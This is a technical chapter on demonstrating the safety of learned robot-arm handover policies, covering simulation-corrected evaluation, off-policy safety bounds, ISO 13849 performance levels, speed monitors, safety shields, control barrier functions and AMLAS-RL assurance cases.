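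### Correcting a large simulated sample

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, and real runs are unbiased but expensive. SureSim, a method from October 2025, combines the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in a small number $n$ of real situations and in a simulated copy of each. They also run it in a much larger number $N$ of situations that exist only in simulation. If $Y_i$ is the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated score, the estimate of the average real score is

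$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated score. The second uses the pairs to correct it.

In one experiment, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate, with a score from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. There were 60 paired items and 700 simulated ones. The average simulated score was 0.175. On the paired items, the real score averaged 0.246 and the simulated score 0.188, so the simulator was too pessimistic by 0.058. The corrected estimate is

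$$0.175+0.058=0.233$$

When the simulator predicts well which items will cause trouble, the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real scores do, so fewer real trials are needed to estimate their average precisely. Here the 90 per cent confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimate that the method needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials than real testing alone would have needed for an equally narrow interval. In a task where simulated and real scores had almost no correlation, the method did not reduce the number of trials needed.

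Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement with the same kind of correction in *Beyond Binary Success*. One policy had a success rate of 65 per cent in a large real sample, but three sets of 20 real trials gave rates between 55 and 75 per cent. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

These are estimates of success rates, where every trial is informative. A saving of 25 per cent would reduce the arm's 3 million hours to 2.25 million, still more than 250 years, and even that saving is doubtful for rare harm. When 300 paired handovers are clean both on the real arm and in simulation, every difference is zero, and so is the correction. But if the real arm has a fault that the simulator lacks, and it shows in 1 per cent of handovers, the engineers would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing 300 clean pairs. A million more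 clean simulations would not lower the upper limit on the rate of failures that the simulator misses, which is about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of real trials.

### Testing a new policy on the old one's data

Real trials of an unproven policy also expose somebody to it. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess introduce in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (November 2026), avoids this by testing a new policy, the *candidate*, on data from an older policy that is already working safely. The method relies on *importance reweighting*. At each step, it divides the probability that the candidate would have chosen the recorded action by the probability that the old policy chose it. The product of these ratios up to a given step is the weight for any cost at that step. If $\pi$ is the old policy and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate, then

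$$J_c(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\right)c_t\right]$$

Suppose the arm's present policy makes a fast approach in 10 per cent of handovers and a slow one in the rest, and the candidate would make a fast approach in 20 per cent. Fast approaches then have a weight of 2 and slow ones about 0.89. If 1,000 recorded handovers include four hard contacts after fast approaches and one after a slow approach, the present policy's cost is 0.005. The estimate for the candidate is

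$$\frac{4\times 2+1\times 0.89}{1000}\approx 0.0089$$

The candidate has not yet touched anyone, so the estimate relies on the present policy's records. The present policy must therefore act with some randomness, so that it sometimes does what the candidate would do. If it never made a fast approach, its records would contain no data on fast approaches. The weights can also become very large. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 150 steps multiplies to about 1,500, and one handover with that weight would dominate the estimate. To prevent this, Tangri and Calliess keep the candidate close to the present policy during training and cap the cumulative weight, at about 2.7 in their experiments.

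#### A bound that allows repeated checking

An estimate is not yet a guarantee, and engineers will want to check the results as data arrive. An *anytime-valid* bound permits this without increasing the chance of error. Dejavu obtains one from an imaginary series of bets against the hypothesis that the candidate's average cost is at least $m$, the cost limit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The starting capital is 1, and after each recorded episode with rescaled cost $Y_n$ it becomes

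$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big)$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the capital has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the candidate passes once the capital reaches 20.

The largest possible bet reproduces the $3/n$ rule. With no reweighting and a limit of 0.01, each clean handover multiplies the capital by $1/0.99$, so the capital reaches 20 after 299 clean handovers. However, a single hard contact reduces it to zero permanently. Dejavu allows at most half that bet, so reaching 20 takes about 600 clean handovers, but one hard contact only halves the capital.

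If the test for each update had a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe policy, the bound on the total chance of error would reach 100 per cent after 20 updates. Dejavu instead divides a fixed lifetime error budget into shares of $\tfrac12,\tfrac16,\tfrac1{12}$ and so on, which never add up to more than 1 however many updates follow. When a test approves a candidate, Dejavu adds that test's share to the next one. When a test refuses a candidate, Dejavu can reuse the data to test the next candidate. In the experiments, the lifetime budget was 7.5 per cent, plus 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe.

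#### Assumptions and results

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- each step's cost has a known maximum;
- the cumulative weights stay below the cap;
- nobody trains or selects the candidate using production data or test results from the current policy;
- the first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own;
- episodes are independent, and the environment does not change.

The last assumption is hard to meet for a handover arm, because workers change their habits as they get used to the arm. The guarantee does not depend on simulator quality, although a poor simulator produces candidates that need more data or fail the test.

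Tangri and Calliess tried the method on three benchmarks, with 20 training runs on each. Each step in which the robot broke the rule in the second column had a cost of 1.

| Benchmark | Rule | Average production data per run | Average weight after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | A running robot must not exceed 3.21 m/s | 9.57 million steps | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | A robot must avoid hazards on the way to a goal | 8.65 million steps | 0.92 |
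| IcyLake | An agent must avoid icy tiles on a small grid | 0.80 million steps | 0.98 |

These totals cover the whole series of updates and the check of the first policy. In the running task, they come to about 9,600 episodes, and the same number of handovers would take 160 hours. Dejavu stayed within its lifetime guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. CPO, which learned directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

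The "production" environments were also simulators, with settings such as motor strength, mass and damping changed from those used in training. The results show that the method can cope with that kind of mismatch, but not that it works on a physical robot, let alone one beside a person.

The last column of the table shows the average weight, which would be exactly 1 if the cap never took effect. Wherever the cap does take effect, it makes the candidate look safer than it is. If the average were 0.80 at every step of the running task, the error could in theory reach about 20 units of cost, four times the limit of 5. The measured costs suggest that the real error was much smaller, but the proof does not strictly cover these runs.

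Dejavu also bounds expected cost, which reflects injury only as well as the cost function and force limit do. It does not reduce the amount of data needed for rare events. With the weight cap of 2.7 and the smaller bets, a clean test of "below one in a million per hour" would take nearly a billion handovers, more than five times as many as testing the candidate directly. A clean test of the arm's budget of 0.01 would take about 1,600 handovers, or 27 hours of ordinary work under the old policy. Dejavu is therefore a promising way to check whether a retrained policy still meets its budget.

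### Starting from dangerous states

Most of those billion handovers would be uneventful. Engineers can learn more from each trial by starting it in a dangerous state, for example with an artificial hand already between the gripper and the bench.

Such tests are good at exposing weaknesses. Xu and colleagues tested two policies that successfully operated a toggle in 85 and 79 per cent of ordinary simulated trials. Under severe changes in lighting, one still succeeded in 83 per cent of trials and the other in only 11 per cent. This would matter in a factory with a skylight, but the result gives no overall failure rate until someone measures how often the lighting changes that severely.

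For harm, the calculation is

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_i P(\text{state }i)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{state }i)$$

where the states do not overlap and cover every way a handover can go. A stress test estimates only the second factor. If 300 trials from the trapped-hand state are clean, the probability of harm in that state is below 1 per cent. If a hand gets trapped in one handover in 10,000, the combined limit is one injury per million handovers, or one every 17,000 hours.

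Splitting the problem this way can greatly reduce the testing needed. To support a claim of one in a million per hour for this state, the engineers would have to show that a hand gets trapped in fewer than one in 600,000 handovers. That takes 1.8 million handovers without a trapped hand, or 30,000 hours, which is a hundredth of the 3 million hours needed for a direct test. The two limits together have a confidence of at least 90 per cent, rather than 95. The 300 stress trials must also represent the ways in which hands really get trapped, including different postures, speeds and parts.

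Simulation allows a related shortcut called *importance sampling*. If a hand gets trapped in one of every 10,000 real handovers, engineers can start half the simulated ones with a trapped hand and count each resulting injury as 1/5,000 of an injury. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used this approach for self-driving cars, but that the real range of situations is hard to model, which can bias the guarantee. If hands get trapped ten times as often as the engineers assume, their estimate of harm from trapping will be a tenth of the true figure, however many handovers they simulate.

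The sum also includes states that nobody has thought of, which appear in neither the stress tests nor the simulator. Only ordinary operation samples these states at their natural frequency, and the $3/n$ rule applies again to that sampling.

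## Enforcing the limit outside the learned policy

Nobody can run the millions of hours of tests needed to show that a learned policy almost never hurts anyone. Engineers can avoid much of that testing if something other than the policy protects the worker, such as a monitor that stops the arm when it moves too fast. The fifth premise is that this protection is dependable. Engineers have known for decades how to make simple protective devices dependable and demonstrate that they are. This is much harder when the protection has to recognise a person or keep a robot from falling over.

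### How reliable the protection has to be

A typical safety function stops the arm if the gripper moves faster than 0.28 m/s. It includes the sensors that measure the speed, the logic that compares the speed with the limit, and the switches and brakes that stop the arm. A fault in any of these parts can disable the function.

ISO 13849-1, ISO's standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. Each level has a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For PL d, the band is

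$$10^{-7}\le \text{PFH}<10^{-6}$$

The upper end is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A failure is dangerous if it leaves people unprotected. A broken sensor that only stops the arm does not count as dangerous.

Designers choose the level by considering how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. ISO's 2025 robot standard covers part of this assessment for common robot functions. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article by the safety-component maker IDEC, lists a new mandatory annex on safety-function performance in Part 2 of the standard.

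The level depends partly on the structure of the circuit, which ISO 13849-1 divides into five categories.

| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable components | Can disable the function |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | Can disable the function, but is less likely |
| 2 | One channel that the machine tests at intervals | Can disable the function until the next test |
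| 3 | Usually two channels | Does not disable the function, though undetected faults can build up |
| 4 | Usually two channels with more thorough checks | Does not disable the function, even if undetected faults build up |

*Diagnostic coverage* (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the built-in checks detect. A rough calculation shows why it matters as much as redundancy. Suppose one channel of the speed monitor fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, a rate $\lambda$ of $3.8\times10^{-6}$ per hour. That is almost four times too often for PL d. Two channels fail together only if the second breaks down while the first has a fault that nobody has detected. Over a service life $T$ of 20 years, or 175,200 hours, this gives

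$$\text{PFH}\approx(1-\text{DC})\,\lambda^2\,T$$

With 90 per cent coverage, the result is about $2.5\times10^{-7}$, within the band for PL d. With no coverage, the result would fall outside that band even with two channels.

The formula does not account for causes that disable both channels at once, such as a shared power supply, or for programming errors, which two processors running the same program would share. ISO 13849-1 addresses programming errors through rules for specifying, reviewing and testing software, and does not assign them a failure rate. This is a problem for neural networks, because a network that fails to detect a hand in poor light has not broken down, so a calculation of component failures will not include the error.

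For the same reason, PFH, the rate at which the protection fails dangerously, is not comparable with a cost budget, which limits how often the policy errs. A handover policy that uses its whole budget of 0.01 presses too hard 0.6 times an hour even when every component works. Suppose a monitor catches every such error until it fails. The worker then loses protection at most once in a million hours, whether the policy errs 0.6 or 6 times an hour. The policy's error rate matters once the monitor has failed dangerously. At 0.6 errors an hour, the next error would reach the worker after about 100 minutes on average, and the worker would receive about five hard contacts a shift until someone noticed the failure.

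### A certified cap on the example arm

The main proposal for certifying robots that learn is to leave the policy uncertified and put a simple, certified monitor around it. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a project summary from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a version built for the manufacturer Hitachi. A learned policy moved a workpiece with a simulated arm while a person entered the workspace, and several protective measures formed an "AI Safety Envelope" around the policy. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and combining them raised it further. The envelope sometimes intervened when the policy would have been safe without it.

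A higher share of safe scenarios is useful, but this too is a simulation statistic. The proposal is most convincing when the protection is simple enough for an assessor to analyse without such statistics.

A monitored speed limit is simple enough. Two channels read the sensors in the arm's joints, calculate how fast each part of the arm is moving, and cut the power if either finds a speed above the limit. For the example arm, the limit for a chest trapped against a shelf is 0.28 m/s. With an effective mass of 10 kg and a chest stiffness of 25 N/mm, the greatest impact force is

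$$0.28\times\sqrt{25{,}000\times10}=140\ \text{N}$$

This is true whatever the policy has learned. The claim about chest force now depends on the arm's mass, the chest's stiffness and the monitor, not on the reward, the simulator or the training data. Engineers can retrain the policy without revisiting that part of the safety case.

The monitor needs a margin, because it reacts only after the arm has passed the threshold. If the reaction takes 50 ms and the policy can accelerate the arm at 2 m/s², the arm can gain another 0.1 m/s. The engineers would have to set the threshold at 0.18 m/s to keep the true speed below 0.28 m/s.

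The arm also needs a limit on force, because a slow arm can still push hard if its motors keep driving. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that controllers that stop a robot after detecting contact react too late to reduce the first peak of an impact. They help mainly with the sustained squeeze that follows. The speed limit therefore has to make the impact less severe, while the force limit restricts how hard the arm can squeeze afterward.

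No monitor can correct a badly chosen limit. If the newer pain measurements are right, the speed limit for a trapped chest should be 0.12 m/s, and even a perfectly reliable monitor set to 0.28 m/s would allow painful contacts.

### Switching to a verified braking manoeuvre

A fixed cap slows the arm even when nobody is near. One way to avoid this is to let the policy move freely as long as a trusted controller could still bring the arm to a safe state. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a *shield* for learned policies. Their policy chose a new target for the joints every 200 ms, while the shield checked the motion every 4 ms:

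1. Plan the next short piece of the movement towards the policy's target, followed by a braking manoeuvre that ends with the arm at rest.
2. Calculate all the space that the arm could occupy until it stops.
3. Calculate all the space that the person could occupy in that time, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, carry out the next piece of the movement. If they do, carry out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

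The safety argument works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It never begins a new movement without a verified way to stop, so at every later moment it either has a new verified plan or can finish the old one. The argument holds for any policy, including an untrained one.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements. Without it, the policy caused dangerous collisions in about 20 per cent of episodes when the targets were random. When the person stood in the direct path, the rate was still about 25 per cent late in training. With the shield, there were no dangerous collisions, although the person walked into the arm after it had stopped in about a tenth of the random-target episodes. The researchers counted these contacts as safe.

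The shield also helped with learning. When a person was in the way, the shielded policy learned to go around them, but the unprotected policy never learned to reach the target, probably because so many of its episodes ended in a collision.

This version of the shield prevents contact with a moving arm, so the robot can hand over a part only if the arm stops and waits for the worker to take it. *Human-Robot Gym* added a mode that permits contact but first slows the arm to 5 mm/s. At that speed, the last centimetre takes two seconds, and the last 30 cm would take a minute.

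#### Allowing contact up to an energy limit

Thumm, Althoff and three colleagues later developed a faster version, SARA shield, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. If the arm could touch the person, the shield checks whether the arm could also trap a body part against the surroundings or between two of its own links. The shield rules out trapping if, for example, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the surface. It then limits the arm's kinetic energy according to the body part, the shape of the contact and whether trapping is possible.

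The researchers tried it on a real arm while a person worked at the same table. The arm covered 93.7 per cent of the distance it would have covered without protection, compared with 55.9 per cent under a shield that stopped the arm before contact.

The arm also stayed within its force limits in the collision tests mentioned earlier. However, the researchers had entered the position of the body part by hand, so the tests did not measure whether the system could find a person.

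The proof assumes that the system can locate the person within a known error and delay, that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. The researchers used a motion-capture system to locate the person. A hand reaching at 2.0 m/s, the speed in ISO's standard on positioning safeguards, would travel 8 cm further than the shield allows for during 0.2 s of braking.

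The proof shows that the arm stays within its energy limits, but the limits themselves need separate justification. For a blunt contact with a trapped hand, the shield allows 0.49 joules. A 10 kg mass with that energy moves at 0.31 m/s, almost twice the 0.16 m/s that follows from the limit for sustained contact. The shield allows the higher speed because it uses a limit for brief impacts and relies on a separate reaction to handle sustained squeezing. For a free hand, it allows 2.0 joules if the arm carries a wedge and 0.49 joules if the contact is blunt. The blunt limit comes from ISO's pain thresholds and the wedge limit from cuts in animal tissue, and an integrator should use the lower of the two.

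### Altering the policy's commands

A control barrier function corrects a command instead of replacing it. The function $h(x)$ gives each state $x$ of the robot a number, which is zero or more when the state is safe. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)+\gamma\,h(x)\ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. At the limit, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all.

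At every control step, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)+\gamma\,h(x)\ge 0$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem, and a computer can solve one this small in a fraction of a millisecond. If the policy's command is already acceptable, the filter passes it on unchanged.

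For the example arm, treat the motion towards the chest as a 10 kg mass that the motors push with a force $f$. At 0.28 m/s its kinetic energy is 0.392 joules, so the barrier function is

$$h=0.392-\tfrac12\times10\times v^2$$

The energy changes at the rate $fv$, so the condition becomes $f\le\gamma h/v$. At 0.2 m/s the margin $h$ is 0.192 joules. With $\gamma=10$ per second, the motors may push with up to 9.6 N. A 5 N command from the policy passes unchanged, while a 20 N command is reduced to 9.6 N. At 0.28 m/s the permitted force is zero, so the arm cannot speed up. It keeps moving at that speed, whereas a monitor would have stopped it.

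Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, point out that a limit on the arm's total energy is stricter than necessary when the direction of contact is known. Their filter counts only the energy of motion towards the expected contact:

$$h=\bar K-\tfrac12\,m_d\,\max(v_d,0)^2$$

Here $\bar K$ is the energy limit, $v_d$ the speed towards the person and $m_d$ the effective mass in that direction. The limit does not restrict retreat or sideways motion. With a limit of 0.05 joules, a research arm reached a peak speed of 0.56 m/s, compared with 0.14 m/s under a limit on total energy and 0.61 m/s with no filter.

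The arm's total energy in that test reached about 1.56 joules, more than thirty times the limit. The filter would not have protected someone standing to the side. The researchers also fixed the direction in advance, but a worker's hand, face and other arm may all be near the gripper at once. They recommend limiting total energy when the direction is unknown.

#### ISO's separation rule as a barrier

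Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method to ISO's rule for keeping a robot and a person apart. Their barrier function is

$$h=d_{\min}-C$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance that the controller predicts between robot and person if the robot starts to stop now, and $C$ is the distance to preserve, 0.25 m in the experiments. The usual calculation assumes that the person keeps moving at a constant speed. This one also uses the person's measured acceleration, so it does not treat someone who is slowing down as if they would keep coming.

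Each controller repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds, with the same recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed scaling | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function alone | 994 | 62.91% |
| Barrier function with a limit on leaving the path | 789 | 92.91% |

The conventional method took about six minutes a lap, and the last method took 19 seconds. The filter without a path limit was fastest, but its evasive movements took the arm far from its path and into the person's workspace, which shows that a filter designed to prevent one hazard can create another.

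The guarantee holds only while some permitted command satisfies the inequality. In a test on a real arm, $h$ sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person approached faster than the arm could reverse. The prediction of the person's motion can also be wrong. If the arm needs 0.55 s to stop and the person accelerates by 2 m/s² more than the controller assumed, the person ends up 0.30 m closer than predicted, which is more than the whole 0.25 m.

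The researchers ran the filter in Python on a desktop processor. It failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004 per cent of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each miss lasted two milliseconds and the controller repeated its previous command, so few would be dangerous. Even so, the misses show how far research software is from a function that is allowed only one dangerous failure in a million hours.

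For the example arm, this filter could cover the approach but not the handover, which happens well inside 0.25 m. Engineers could combine an uncertified filter with a certified speed monitor. The filter would keep the arm below the threshold so the monitor would rarely stop production. The safety claim would depend only on the monitor.

### Five hard cases

A speed cap is enough to establish the claim about blunt contact with the chest. The robot could still hurt the worker in several other ways, some of which require much more complex protection.

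At 0.28 m/s, the example arm's effective mass carries 0.39 joules. SARA shield allows only 0.02 joules when a sharp edge on the gripped part could trap a hand, which limits the arm to 0.063 m/s. The integrator could lower the monitor's speed cap only for sharp parts, but something would then have to identify each part reliably, and using a camera with a neural network would make the protection depend on learning again. Using 0.063 m/s for every part avoids this and adds less than five seconds to the last 30 cm, though covering the edge would be better still.

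If the robot drops a 2 kg part from a height of one metre, the part lands with about 20 joules, fifty times the energy of the capped arm. A speed monitor does not prevent drops, and cutting the power could cause one if the gripper needs power to hold the part. The usual remedy is a gripper held closed by springs or a mechanical lock. The policy must also be unable to open the gripper by mistake, so the release command needs its own interlock, such as one that blocks release until a sensor detects the worker pulling on the part. These are ordinary engineering measures, but each adds a safety function with its own reliability target.

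When a hand is trapped against the bench, the robot's speed must be capped at 0.16 m/s. At ISO's general reduced speed of 0.25 m/s, the impact could reach about 217 N and exceed the contact limit. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* also criticises the ISO speed because a heavy robot moving that fast can exceed the contact limits.

Stopping the arm may not free a trapped hand. In the contact test, the directional filter reduced the peak force from 13.4 to 10.3 N, but a steady push of about 9 N remained with or without it. An arm with locked brakes could likewise hold a hand against the bench with much more force. SARA adds a reaction that responds to contact within 100 ms. In that time, an arm whose motors kept it moving at 0.16 m/s would travel 16 mm, which corresponds to 1,200 N on the standard's model of a hand. The motors must therefore be unable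 to push that hard, and the worker needs a way to get the hand out after the arm has stopped.

Any protection that speeds the arm up when nobody is near must detect people, and the detector may itself be learned. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* used a neural network to find obstacles in laser-scanner data. The robot stopped if the network found more than 0.1 per cent of an inner zone occupied, and slowed to 70 per cent of its speed if only the outer zone was. The researchers call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

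People came to load and unload material every 12 to 15 minutes. If the network missed one approach in a thousand, it would miss one every 200 to 250 hours. Not every miss would injure someone, but that rate is at least 4,000 times the upper limit for PL d. In a zone of one cubic metre, the 0.1 per cent threshold is one litre, more than twice the volume of a hand, so a worker who reached in with only a hand might not trigger a stop.

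A sensor can stop a robot for a person without recognising one, by reacting to any object that comes too close. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on a newly certified device for sensing a robot's surroundings. Parma and colleagues also report that systems with certified real-time tracking of people have begun to reach the market, thanks to a 2022 specification for camera-based protective equipment. In a handover, though, the hand is supposed to come close, so a sensor that stops for every object would stop each delivery. The integrator can let the arm slow down instead, but this again requires a fixed cap for the last stretch. A detector that learns from data also raises the legal question of whether it needs assessment by a notified body.

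All the methods so far end with the robot at rest, which is unsafe for a humanoid that has lost power, because it falls. If a 60 kg humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 470 joules, more than a thousand times the energy of the capped arm. Its fallback has to be a controller that can keep it standing or lower it gently from almost any posture, on the real floor, possibly after a push. This controller may be as complex as the policy it replaces, and may also be learned.

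In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for a robot, so that withdrawing its permission to act triggers the right response. A humanoid might kneel, and an arm might set its load down before stopping. This is sensible, but reaching the exit state then becomes a safety function. For now, keeping people out of falling range is easier to justify. Certifying only the monitor works well for machines that can simply stop, but humanoids are the clearest example of machines that can't.

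### The cost in speed

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* compares how much different kinds of protection slow a robot arm. Six people each did five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while a motion-capture system recorded them. The researchers then simulated an arm moving back and forth across the same table. The results table gives the average share of its unprotected movement that the arm, fitted with a blunt gripper, completed under protection.

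| Protection | Movement completed | Proved safe under the researchers' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when someone is near | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
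| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The constant speed cap reduced the arm's output by about 60 per cent, and SARA shield reduced it by about 7 per cent. The cap reduced output more because it applies no matter where the person is. To recover the difference, a factory would need to measure the position of every body part continuously, with sensors and software reliable enough for a safety function.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. The example arm has a minute for each part, and moving a metre out and a metre back takes 12.5 seconds even at 0.16 m/s, so the simple cap is plainly the better choice here. On a much faster line, the manufacturer would have to choose between a fence and a much more complicated safety case.

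### What the Mantis certificate covers

Mantis Robotics, a Californian company, announced in February 2026 that its MR-1 arm was certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. D2P Magazine, quoting the company's release, reports that the arm can work without a fence at up to 10 m/s and carry 5 kg. Built-in sensors detect objects within its range, and the arm adjusts its speed. All 47 of its safety functions are certified to PL d. SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of a large testing company, issued the certificate.

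This is good evidence that a fast arm can have dependable proximity sensing, the lack of which was until recently a strong objection to working without fences. A buyer can expect the certified functions to be as reliable as stated. But the number of functions is a poor measure of the overall risk. If a worker's protection depends on five PL d functions, and the failure of any one would leave the worker exposed, the combined rate could be close to five dangerous failures per million hours.

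ISO 10218-1 covers the robot but not the application, which includes the workpiece, bench and worker. The company describes the MR-1 as "safe out of the box", but an integrator who bought the arm for the handover job would still have to set the speed limits for the worker's hands and face, deal with sharp edges and dropped parts, and measure the contact forces at the bench. A certificate for the arm's safety functions also does not cover a handover policy that someone loads later. The policy does not have to become more reliable, provided that the certified functions catch every error that could hurt someone.

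## Putting the evidence into an argument an assessor can test

A certificate for the arm's safety functions covers only part of what the safety officer must judge. Bench measurements support the speed limit, experiments on volunteers support the force limit, and simulated and real handovers support the policy. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim, so an assessor can look for a step that fails. Engineers also call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

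### Claims and the doubts that defeat them

A safety case, as defined in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), must show that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment, so every claim in it needs a *context*. For example, the claim "The arm never presses on the worker's hand with more than 140 N" may be true with one gripper, at one bench, with adult workers, but false under other conditions.

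The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or a published study to support it. The six premises that link a cost budget to a safe workplace are claims of this kind.

A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat it. A recorded contact of 160 N would show that the 140 N claim is false. A badly calibrated instrument would remove the evidence for the claim without showing that the claim is false. Even accurate readings would not support the claim if the policy responds differently to a metal instrument than to a hand. Engineers can answer a doubt with new evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or record it as unresolved and let the safety officer decide whether it matters.

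### Six stages for a learned policy

AMLAS suits *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from labelled examples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples, because it generates its own experience. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for such policies as AMLAS-RL. Each of its six stages must produce its own part of the safety argument.

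| Stage | What the engineers must produce | For the example arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the policy | At most 1 per cent of handovers above 140 N |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can train and test against | A cost of 1 for a handover above 140 N |
| 3. Data management | Justified data requirements, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | Ranges for friction, delay and hand position in the simulator |
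| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The frozen network, with a record of its reward and budget |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log | Handovers that start with a hand close to the bench |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Handovers with the real cameras, gripper and speed monitor |

If the policy fails at any stage, the engineers go back to an earlier one.

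Stage 3 differs most from the original method. AMLAS requires training data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In AMLAS-RL these requirements apply largely to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the whole operating environment and give the policy the same kind of input as the real sensors. Training also has to revisit important states often enough.

A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy. Developers who know the tests can fit the policy to them, even without meaning to. The developers check whether the policy meets its requirements, while the verification team tries to find out when it fails.

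AMLAS-RL assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. A force limit of 140 N would therefore pass through all of its six stages without anyone checking whether it protects the worker.

### A vehicle that passed its tests on average

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle had to reach its destination before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle, and spend no more than 20 time steps of a mission in unsafe zones. The developers tested the trained policy in 1,000 trials with random starting positions. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 further trials and used it to calculate the same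 quantities.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal tests | Random verification | Probabilistic model | Start near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 17.52 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The policy met all three requirements in the random trials but missed two of them near the obstacle. Random starts seldom put the vehicle there, so the policy's poor results near the obstacle had little effect on the averages. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3 to revise the training and test plans.

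Averages could also hide violations in the trials that the vehicle passed, because the requirement for unsafe zones applies to each mission and the test results give only the mean. A vehicle that spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on 80 per cent of its missions and 60 steps on the rest would average 16, yet it would break the limit on one mission in five. For the example arm, an assessor should ask for separate results for a free hand, a hand near the bench and a hand under the gripper, each with its own limit.

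The vehicle's success rates are too close to the threshold to settle much. Imrie and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 trials the 95 per cent interval around 60.2 per cent runs from about 57 to 63 per cent. To show that a policy with a true rate of 60.8 per cent exceeds 60 per cent, the team would need about 10,000 trials. The failure near the obstacle is uncertain too: a policy that succeeded 60 per cent of the time there would do as badly as 57.6 per cent in about a quarter of such tests. (The collision figure of 7.56 per cent does not correspond to a whole number of collisions in 1,000 trials, so the reported number of trials or the percentage is probably wrong.)

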